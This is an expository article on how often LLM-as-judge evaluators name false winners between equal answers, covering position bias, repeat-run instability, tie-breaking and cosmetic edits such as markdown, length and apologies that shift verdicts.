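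It isn't clear why Llama treated blank answers differently. Two empty strings are as identical as two copies of a sentence, so the judge can't have simply called a tie whenever the answers matched. It may need some text to compare, or the empty slots may make the prompt look malformed. The June version doesn't include raw replies that outsiders could check for an explanation. All 40 verdicts on blank answers concern the same empty pair, and only the question and other parts of the prompt can vary. They therefore show only that Llama mishandles one unusual input, which the two Qwen judges handled correctly.

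Blank answers occur in practice, for instance when a model times out or reaches its length limit before writing anything visible. If both models fail this way, Llama will award a win to one of them. An evaluator can prevent this with a line of code that records a tie, or no credit, before the pair reaches the judge.

### The same content in different words

Usami and colleagues also built pairs of answers that make the same points in different words, because judges rarely have to compare identical texts and see pairs like these more often. For each of ten tasks, they wrote a checklist of five requirements and produced answers that met zero, one, two, three, four and five of them. Each answer met all the requirements that the previous one did and one more, so the checklist determined which answer was better. The answers for each task were similar in length, so the judge couldn't succeed by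 picking the longer one.

An equal pair was two differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Each judge saw 60 such pairs in both orders. The counts below are grouped by the four outcomes described in the previous section. The last column gives the share of the 120 verdicts that named a winner.

| Judge | Same slot both times | Same answer both times | Winner in one order only | Tie both times | False preference rate |
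|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 | 26% |

All three judges called a tie on every pair of identical texts. When the wording differed, Llama never called a tie and Qwen2.5-14B did so once in 120 verdicts. A tie on identical text may therefore show only that the judge detects the match, and it is weak evidence of how the judge will handle two equally good answers that look different.

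The breakdown also shows which false preferences an order swap would remove. If an evaluator counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, Llama's false preferences fall from 100% of verdicts to 2 of 60 pairs, and Qwen2.5-32B's disappear. But Qwen2.5-14B still picks a winner in 27 of the 60 pairs (45%).

Usami and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-14B as a mixture of position bias and stable preference, but its counts are also consistent with random picking. It named a winner both times on 59 pairs. Random picks would give about 29.5 pairs of each kind, with a standard deviation of just under 4, so the observed split of 32 to 27 is within one standard deviation of that average. Llama's split of 58 to 2 is far too lopsided to be random.

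Most of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences came from pairs where it named a winner in only one order. One would expect this from a judge with a fairly high threshold for naming a winner. Slight biases toward one answer and one position may together cross the threshold, but when the order changes they oppose each other and the judge calls a tie.

The judges also differed in how well they detected real differences. When one answer met a single extra requirement, Qwen2.5-14B picked it in all 100 verdicts, Qwen2.5-32B in 94 and Llama in 61. Llama did not reach 75% accuracy until the better answer met four extra requirements. A judge that always picks the same slot is right half the time when it sees every pair in both orders, so Llama's 61% was only 11 points above what its position bias alone would have produced.

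Qwen2.5-14B was the most sensitive of the three to small differences, but it names a winner almost every time, even when the answers are equal. If half of the pairs in an evaluation are equal and the other half differ by one requirement, the chance that a pair really differs is still about 50% when Qwen2.5-14B names a winner. With Qwen2.5-32B, the chance rises to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.258), or about 78%.

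The stricter prompt described in the previous section made Qwen2.5-32B miss half of the one-requirement differences, but the model still found all of the five-requirement differences. In June the authors concluded that prompting changes a judge's threshold for picking a winner but not its ability to tell answers apart, a claim they withdrew in the later version.

These pairs are equal only by the checklist's criteria. No human readers rated the answers in the June study, so some of Qwen2.5-14B's 27 stable choices might reflect differences that readers would also see. The choices that depended on position are harder to defend, because the judge picked a different answer when the same two texts swapped places.

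### Perfect null results and missed differences

The later version of the study ran a larger test of identical text, using 102 benchmark items that the researchers had not used before. It matched null pairs, in which both slots held the same text, to pairs with a known better answer. Two of the four test conditions used a strict prompt that encouraged ties.

None of the four conditions produced a false preference on the null pairs, so the strict prompt could not improve on the other prompt there. But both strict-prompt conditions missed the threshold that Usami and colleagues set for usefulness, which requires the judge to find the better answer often enough when there is one.

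A program that replies "tie" to every question would also show no false preferences in 102 pairs. A null test can reveal that a judge reports differences that don't exist, but checking whether it detects real ones requires a positive control, which is a pair with a known difference. The zero is also somewhat uncertain, because a judge with an actual false preference rate of nearly 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 102 pairs.

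Usami and colleagues then ran the same items through newer judge configurations. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, named a winner on 2 of the 102 identical pairs. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, and the researchers did not certify this condition as passing. Errors at the observed rate would matter little in a ranking. Even if every comparison were between equal answers and every false preference went to the same model, a 2% rate would raise that model's win rate by only one percentage point.

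In the same rerun, the team set aside 612 comparisons by another judge because its output failed their validity check. This precaution is especially important in a null test. If a parser records unreadable replies as ties, a judge that writes nonsense gets a perfect score on identical pairs. Evaluators should report the number of invalid replies next to the number of ties.

A separate extension covered 485 more items and 2,910 valid verdicts. Both of its conditions passed overall, even though the result was weak, at 58 out of 154, for instruction following, where the judge has to check whether an answer did what the user asked. These items made up nearly a third of the total. Usami and colleagues therefore certified only the overall results, not any subject area. The overall pass is of little use to an evaluator who mainly needs to judge instruction following.

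### Programs that provably do the same thing

Identical answers are certain to be equal, but a judge may recognize this too easily. Differently worded answers are a harder test, though they may not really be equal. Short programs can be written differently and still be checked for equivalence, because a tester can run two of them on every allowed input and verify that they do the same thing.

Usami and colleagues built 96 items this way from eight families of programming tasks. Each judge had to call a tie between two correct programs and prefer a correct program to a faulty one. The study collected 2,880 verdicts, and all six test conditions passed on both requirements. This is the best evidence so far that an AI judge can call a tie between equal answers that look different and still pick the better answer when there is one.

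The programs had an exact standard of equality, whether they do the same thing, and a judge that understands the code can apply it. There is no such test for whether two answers are equally helpful or equally well explained, so the results don't show that newer judges have overcome the problems of the three older ones. The researchers planned a similar set of equivalent answers in ordinary language but left it out of their results. They also don't claim that people would consider the paired programs equally good in every respect.

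A follow-up experiment suggests that these ties can be fragile. The team took 32 of the items and added a third program, C, to the prompt. They told the judge to compare only A and B, so C could not win. C was faulty when A and B were equivalent, and was a second correct program when one of them was faulty. The version without C carried the same instruction to make the comparison fair.

For Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the results out of 64 verdicts were as follows:

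| Prompt | Pair | Correct without C | Correct with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Two equivalent programs | 64 | 55 |
| Strict | Two equivalent programs | 64 | 62 |
| Neutral | One correct, one faulty | 59 | 63 |
| Strict | One correct, one faulty | 59 | 63 |

With the neutral prompt, adding an irrelevant faulty program, C, led Qwen3.8 to name a winner between equivalent programs in 9 of 64 verdicts. Without C, it had called a tie every time. On pairs with a real difference, adding C helped Qwen3.8, perhaps because a second correct program gave it something to check the others against. The equivalent pairs and the pairs with a real difference used different kinds of C, so the experiment can't show whether the harm came from the faulty code or from having a third program at all. gpt-oss was right in every verdict, with and without C. A third judge, Nvidia's Nemotron, stopped after 320 of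 its 512 planned verdicts, and the researchers reported no success rates for it.

This matters for evaluators who show a judge several answers at once, because a judge that passes a test on pairs may still not treat two equal answers as equal when a third appears beside them. But the experiment was small and exploratory, and every item came from the same eight families.

### Recent commercial judges

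The controlled tests cover only a handful of judges, most of them open-weight models. No published test with identical text and stated counts appears to include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, such as the three on Artificial Analysis's current judging panel. Newer models seem likely to have a low false preference rate on identical text, since even Llama-3.1-8B had one, but this is an extrapolation.

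Landesberg's counts for GPT-5 provide indirect evidence for a rough estimate on pairs that are equal but not identical. Of the study's 7,000 pairs, about 4,190 received tied scores when GPT-5 scored each answer separately. The reference labels favored one answer in 3,662 of these, leaving roughly 520 pairs that appeared equal by both measures. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it called only about 270 ties across all 7,000 pairs, and about 77 of those were among the 3,662 pairs with a favored answer. Even if all the remaining ties fell among the 520 apparently equal pairs, GPT-5 picked a winner in more than 60% of them.

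This is weaker evidence than a null test, because the reference labels may not reflect real differences that GPT-5 detected. It still suggests that GPT-5 rarely rates answers as tied unless they are very close.

Zhao and colleagues controlled their pairs more tightly by adding citation-like text to one of two answers and leaving the substance the same. Their questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added text 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. The judges often described this answer in their explanations as better supported or easier to verify. A judge could produce any of these figures and still score perfectly on identical text, because it might call a tie only when the two texts match.

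## Repeated judging of answers that are nearly equal

Judges often compare two competent answers that differ in wording but barely in quality. Testers rarely know that such a pair is exactly equal, so they can't count false preferences directly. They can instead check whether the verdict changes when they run the judge again or swap the order of the answers. If the judge picks a different winner, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

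### The same comparison fifty times

Abel Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics, each with one answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the answers in random order and ties allowed. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of runs in which the judge departs from its most common verdict. If 40 of 50 runs favor the same answer, the flip rate is 20%. It averaged 13.6% across the two judges but varied widely by question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge's rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could choose among three verdicts.

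Two single runs disagree more often than the flip rate alone would indicate. If the flip rate is 20% and only two verdicts are possible, they disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical variation in the provider's systems. Position bias could also explain them if the order of the answers still varied between runs, as it did in the main experiment. One question had a flip rate of 50%, which is what a judge that always picks the same position would produce. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

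The separate scores were very close, with average gaps of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither set of answers scored significantly higher across all the questions, and Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can amplify differences that don't exist. But that test only shows that neither model's answers were consistently better from one question to the next, and the two answers to any particular question may still have been unequal. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so noise alone would separate two averages of 50 scores by only about 0.1. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, which suggests that the judges had slight but steady preferences on many questions, though it's unclear from the scores whether these reflected quality or style.

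A single run matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 runs to reach a 90% match and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

These figures measure how stable a judge's verdict is, not whether it is correct. A judge that picks one of two answers 55% of the time needs about 270 runs before its majority verdict has a 95% chance of matching that preference, and the preference may still be a bias.

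The study used only two judges, both small, older models from one provider, and Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, whose answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. Ordinary evaluations contain easier pairs and should have fewer flips. GPT-4o-mini also favored answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan reports this as position bias but acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own writing, since GPT-4o-mini wrote every A answer.

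### Order matters more when the answers are close

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a framework by Shi and colleagues with three measures: repetition stability (whether the judge repeats its verdict), position consistency (whether it picks the same answer when the answers swap positions) and preference fairness (whether its inconsistent verdicts favor one position). Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, and that judges are least consistent when that gap is small.

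Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 13 judges, including some of the leading models of 2025. They used 650 questions with six answers each, and every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. The table shows how often the two verdicts conflicted, including cases where a judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

| Judge | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
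|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50-question sample) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both have conflict rates of nearly a quarter on difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The human figures aren't directly comparable with the others because different people judged the two orders, so their conflicts include ordinary disagreements between people. As in a null test, a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score.

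The same study also tested transitivity, which requires a judge that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. For each question, the researchers calculated the minimum number of the 30 verdicts they would have to change to make the judge's preferences fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on answers from one model.

But most of these changes come from order conflicts. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. Gemini had conflicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 changes per question and leaves only about 0.3 for contradictions between different pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, order conflicts account for 6.54 of 6.70 changes. Some cycles may go uncounted, because a conflicting pair can be settled in whichever direction fits the ranking. Still, the high scores are mainly evidence of unstable verdicts on single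 pairs.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, which reduced order conflicts by 16.1%. Shifting criteria may therefore cause some of these conflicts, but most remained.

Judges differ in which slot they favor, and an order conflict doesn't show which one it is. Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare 500 answers with a reference answer in both orders, and calculated each judge's slot bias with the formula given earlier. On the scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each had a bias of 0.33 toward the second slot, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano had a bias of 0.89 toward the first.

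When the same answer appeared in both slots, DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%, compared with 42.3% for Nemotron. DeepSeek and Qwen would therefore have looked almost unbiased in a test that used only identical answers. Slot bias may affect these two judges mainly when the texts differ, so a tester should also measure it on answers that are close but different.

These biases changed which answers won. In a tournament that kept the answers in a fixed order, DeepSeek selected the last of four answers for 44.6% of prompts, and Nemotron selected the first for 67.5%. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%.

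Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order changes can help some judges but not others. Seo (2026) tested this filter in *When the Judge Acts* on judges that pick the best of three or four generated images. A small judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, changed its choice on about 60% of 300 prompts when the images appeared in a different order. On the 121 prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders, its choices beat random selection by 0.141 on a human rating scale from 0 to 1. On the other 179, its choices were 0.030 worse than random. With a larger judge that had little position bias, the same filter mostly discarded good decisions.

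Agreement with a second judge was a poor substitute. When the small judge agreed with a weaker judge that also favored the early slots, its choices were 0.060 worse than random.

### What judges choose when people see a tie

Consistency tests can't detect a judge that always prefers the same irrelevant feature. To detect one, researchers can look at pairs that people consider equal. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators chose A, B or a tie on five criteria, and twelve AI judges then did the same.

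The judges called far fewer ties than the annotators did. The annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of comparisons, mostly because neither answer was harmful. But on safety in Yoruba, three of the judges agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time, because they almost always named a winner.

When humans called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The 68.7% average covers both orders of presenting the answers, so a simple preference for one position can't explain it. Suppose people would call 30% of comparisons ties and the judge picks a winner in 80% of those. A model that always wrote the longer answer, and was otherwise equal to its rival, would then have a win rate of about 54.5%.

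Even when a pair was labeled a tie, the longer answer may sometimes have been better, perhaps because it contained more useful content. Mikhailov and colleagues had only one annotator judge each pair, with a later review, so a tie doesn't prove that most people would see no difference. On overall quality, AI judges and people favored longer answers about equally when the lengths were similar. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the AI judges favored the longer one 9.1 percentage points more than people did. To separate the effect of length from that of content, a tester has to change one while keeping the other the same.

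Combining judges doesn't reliably correct these errors. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five judges that best matched the human verdicts all agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of those cases, they all picked the same winner when the annotator had called a tie.

AI judges vary in how often they call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o called a tie in 32% of comparisons between generated job interviews, and Llama 3.3 did in 17%. Exact agreement between these two judges was as low as 30.5% in some comparisons, but it rose above 85% in every comparison when the researchers counted a tie as compatible with either winner. Most of the disagreement was over whether to name a winner, and the judges rarely picked opposite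 winners.

### When breaking a tie recovers a real difference

A judge that rarely calls ties may still be detecting real differences. The strongest evidence comes from Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and a judge picks one to show the user. The main benchmark had 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and a program selected the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

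GPT-5 gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the program usually had to guess among them. Landesberg measures the cost with a figure called recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Suppose the four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better, so its recovery is 0%, even though one answer is clearly the best. In the benchmark, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

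Direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on the matched pairs described in earlier sections. The sample included 500 pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which inflated the recovery figures. But the judge was also right on most of the pairs where only the separate scores had tied, so always calling a tie there would have discarded useful information.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of a method that checks which key facts each answer contains. When people had chosen a clear winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with them in 436 more cases than the other method did, but it also picked the opposite winner in 285 more cases.

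Repeated scoring can also break ties, though it helped less. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so the new winners were often no better than a guess.

Direct comparison can also make selection worse. Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with this method and 26.2% when it scored the answers separately. GPT-5's was 68.6% with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with separate scoring. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they show that the gain on single pairs may not carry over to a choice among four.

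Slot bias is one possible reason. Gondara and colleagues compared scoring formats by how often a judge's top choice was among the answers GPT-4 had rated highest. A random choice would be among them 35.7% of the time.

| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matched the reference: DeepSeek | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 48.1% |
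| Score from 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 48.3% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 60.7% | 61.6% | 53.7% |
| Every pair compared once | 4–10% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 37.8% |

The pairwise tournament left the fewest ties but was less accurate than scoring answers from 0 to 100. With Nemotron, the judge with the strongest slot bias, the tournament was barely more accurate than chance. Each pair appeared in only one order, so a tournament that balanced the order might have done better.

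The choice of format mattered less after training. Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the answers DeepSeek selected under each format and found no consistent ranking among the formats. Their experiment could reliably detect only win-rate differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more.

Pairwise judging may also strengthen other biases, as *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues. The choice between scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs affects the verdict more when the answers are closer. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's separate scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 77.7% of the time on answers from different models, but only 41.5% on answers from the same model. Breaking a tie helps if the judge can detect the remaining difference and its biases don't outweigh that difference, but a low tie rate can't show whether either condition holds.

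### When both answers are useless

A tie can mean that both answers are excellent or that neither is usable. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to show an answer to a user or train a model on it, although it doesn't affect a win rate.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's researchers asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers. The annotators could say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid". They had no ordinary tie option, so anyone who thought two usable answers were equal had to pick one.

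The team removed every pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. This keeps arbitrary preferences between useless answers out of the data, but a reward model trained on the remaining pairs cannot learn from them what to do when both answers fail.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a similar format for AI judges, with four verdicts: A, B, "both good" and "both bad". *REPA* (2025) is a set of about 1,000 pairs of Russian answers with human verdicts that include "both good" and "both bad". Eight AI judges tested on it were far from perfect, and their model rankings only partly matched human preferences. This overall result doesn't establish how well judges recognize that both answers are bad.

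There is little evidence on how judges handle pairs in which both answers are poor. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 declared ties in 4.25% of cases, including those where both answers were poor, which suggests that it often picked a winner between two poor answers. But a judge with a single tie option may behave differently from one that can reject both answers. A useful test would give the same judge a prompt with each option, and include pairs with one good answer to check that it doesn't reject both answers too often.

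Picking the less bad answer can also be reasonable. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) has a model choose between two wrong answers, with only "1 or 2" allowed as verdicts, to produce preferences for training. If the correct answer to a sum is 1,000, 999 is closer than 5, and a preference for it may carry useful information. Under a rubric that gives credit only for the exact answer, both deserve zero, and the same preference would be false. Even when the preference is legitimate, it shows only that 999 is better than 5, so a program that treats every winner as a good answer would accept a wrong one.

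## Experiments that change only wording or layout

Researchers separate the effect of length or layout from that of content by using cosmetic perturbations, which are edits that change how an answer is written or laid out but not its content. Putting "Canberra." in bold type is one example. If the rubric covers only correctness, the bold and plain versions deserve the same score, and a judge comparing them side by side should call a tie.

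Verdicts also change when the same comparison is repeated without edits, so an edit counts as having an effect only if the verdicts move mostly in one direction, such as toward the version with bold text, or change more often than they do on the unedited repeats.

Testers can edit either the answers or the judge's instructions. Editing one answer can make it win even though its content hasn't improved. New instructions apply to both answers, so they favor one model only if they strengthen a bias toward its style. But if rewording the instructions without altering their meaning changes the verdict, the answers alone didn't determine it.

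### Spacing, paraphrase and length

Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organization RAND, to automate such tests. A language model changes each answer's layout (by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrases the text, or makes it longer or shorter while keeping the facts. It also produces a "label flip", a rewrite that reverses the correct verdict. This is a positive control, because the judge's verdict should change.

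The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges of student essays scored from 1 to 6 (the Persuade benchmark) and of two sets of possibly harmful answers, which mostly call for a yes-or-no verdict (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table gives the share of items on which a judge returned the expected score, averaged over the four judges.

| Edit | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
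|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain repeat) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes | 35–52.5% | 50–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65% |
| Label flip | not tested | 63.3% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. This is true on Persuade and HarmBench, but the reverse is true on FORTRESS. The repeats with unchanged text also weaken the conclusion. On Persuade, the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on most of the reformatted ones, so little suggests that layout caused the failures. They also did much better on paraphrased essays than on unchanged ones, which is hard to explain except as noise.

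Each test used only about ten items, so the results could be quite noisy. A judge that passes five out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The ranking of the edits also depends on the measure. Averaged over the four judges, the scores for paraphrased essays were off by 0.95 points, which was worse than two of the three layout changes (0.5 and 0.7) but better than the other (1.3).

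On FORTRESS, the judges handled most layout changes well but gave the expected verdict on only half of the flipped answers, which were the positive control. On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work so that the records violated the rubric. Three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this benchmark, caught 11.

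### Markdown against plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a larger experiment on markdown, the markup that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. A model answered 50 questions, writing each answer once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A similar score measures the preference for an answer padded to nearly three times its original length.

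| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Named a winner on 30 of the markdown pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 93% |

A bias of 0.76 can change a ranking. If 30% of comparisons are between equally good answers and one model always writes in markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give that model a win rate of about 61% even if it were no better than its rival.

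GPT-4o had the smallest style bias but still picked a winner in 28 of 30 pairs. It chose markdown 16 times and prose 12 times, so its preferences would mostly cancel out in a ranking. A judge can therefore have a bias score near zero and still have a high rate of false preferences.

Length bias varied by judge. Three preferred the padded answer, Claude leaned toward the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In a control with 25 answers cut to about 40% of their length, all five picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Claude did not prefer short answers in general.

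Soumik also reports a position bias of at most 0.04 and calls it negligible, but measured it only on identical texts. On 400 ordinary pairs from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark, GPT-4o declared a tie 4% of the time when it judged each pair in a single order. When it judged both orders and Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the tie rate rose to 21%. Order evidently still mattered when the answers differed.

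The study mainly compared nine debiasing strategies, including detailed rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, order swaps and votes over several runs. Swapping the order changed the style bias by at most 0.06, as expected for a stable surface preference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, cutting the bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Raising a judge's agreement with people did not always reduce its style bias. Combining a rubric, reasoning and an order swap raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, the largest gain for any judge, but its style bias rose slightly, to 0.73. Reasoning alone raised agreement to 65% but cut Claude's ties from 24% to 4%, even though people had called 24% of those pairs ties. An evaluator who chose a prompt by agreement alone could end up with a judge that picks a winner between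 equal answers more often.

However, order swaps lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the correct labels from 83.5% to 76% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Agreement fell because conflicting verdicts became ties.

### Apologies, sources and a confident tone

Some surface features influence judges because they usually accompany good answers. Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 judges with answers to 576 safety-related prompts. They paired each answer with a copy that added an apology, a fake source, extra words or a closing offer of further help, and asked the judges which was safer. In a second test, they added the same feature to all of one model's answers and measured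 how much its win rate against another model changed.

| Added feature | Net preference over the original, in points | Change in a model's win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Extra words | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the version with an apology, even when the harmful text after it was unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference, at 97 points, while Cohere's Command R preferred the version without one by 49 points. The larger Command R Plus was almost neutral. Using juries of several models reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

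The win-rate changes are smaller, probably because the two models' answers often differed in safety and the apology could change the verdict only in close cases. They are still substantial, since an apology that adds 15 points would raise a 50% win rate to 65%.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had no reason to consider style, whereas the judges above had at least a vague reason to consider an apology. The researchers took answers that obeyed three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs, and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The prompt told the judge to consider only whether an answer followed the rules and to ignore length.

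Under those instructions, every pair should have tied. Four open-weight judges called ties on only 2% to 7% of pairs when they were given both versions together. When they scored each version separately on a scale of 1 to 7, 85% to 93% of pairs tied.

Some of those ties may only reflect the coarse scale, but the results of a second test are harder to explain that way. The researchers changed an answer so that it broke one, two or all three rules, then made it more assertive. The assertive tone often led judges to prefer an answer that broke one or two rules when they compared answers in pairs. When they scored each answer separately, they ranked the answer that followed all the rules higher about as often as before the tone change.

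Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the losing answers in ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The rewrite changed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. The conclusion is less secure here because some of the rewrites may have been better answers. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers from much older models, with instructions to make them sound expert without changing the facts.

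### Is the edited answer still equally good?

In most of these experiments, the tester has to show that the edit left quality unchanged, which can be difficult. If the edit changes only spacing, a program can delete all blank space from both versions and check that the remaining characters match. This check isn't enough for a poem or a Python program, where line breaks and indentation affect meaning.

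Rewording is harder to check. In the Judge Reliability Harness, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and people could reject them. *Safer or Luckier?* adds fake sources to answers, in one example putting "According to Wikipedia and academic research" in tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. A judge that marks this answer down may be right, because a false claim of authority makes misinformation more misleading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, however, treat the addition as irrelevant to safety and say it's unclear why judges disliked it.

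*perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM catalog of 68 text edits, measures whether the edits preserve meaning. A Llama model compared the original and edited texts. Tran also recorded how many characters had changed, because a "same meaning" verdict is uninformative if the text barely changed. The model rated formatting edits as always keeping the meaning, and edits to individual words as keeping it 74% of the time. As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately changed the content, and the model rated only 15% of those as having the same meaning.

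This approach still relies on one AI judge to validate tests for others, and it measures meaning rather than quality. An essay full of typos may mean exactly what the clean version does and still deserve a lower mark. Tripathi and colleagues avoided both problems in their formatting experiment because a program could check the three rules, but this works only where the rubric can be reduced to such rules.

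### When style is part of quality

A judge that prefers a clear layout may be serving the reader, since a list of installation steps is easier to follow than a dense paragraph. Soumik's results by topic give this some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always preferred markdown for math questions, but for creative writing Gemini's bias fell to 0.25 and Claude's to zero. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers.

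To test this, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which slot held the markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong style bias chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias.

Two people provide limited evidence for that conclusion. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, close to chance, so the 57% may combine different personal tastes. Other readers might prefer markdown more strongly. But even if 70% of readers preferred it, Gemini's 97% would be much higher.

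AI judges aren't always more influenced by appearance than people are. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three AI judges compared 500 pairs of reports by data-analysis agents. People favored visually rich reports more than the AI judges did. The AI judges favored the agent that had made more tool calls (68% against 61% for people) or generated more files (72% against 65%). The number of files is also a surface feature, though a less obvious one than a chart.

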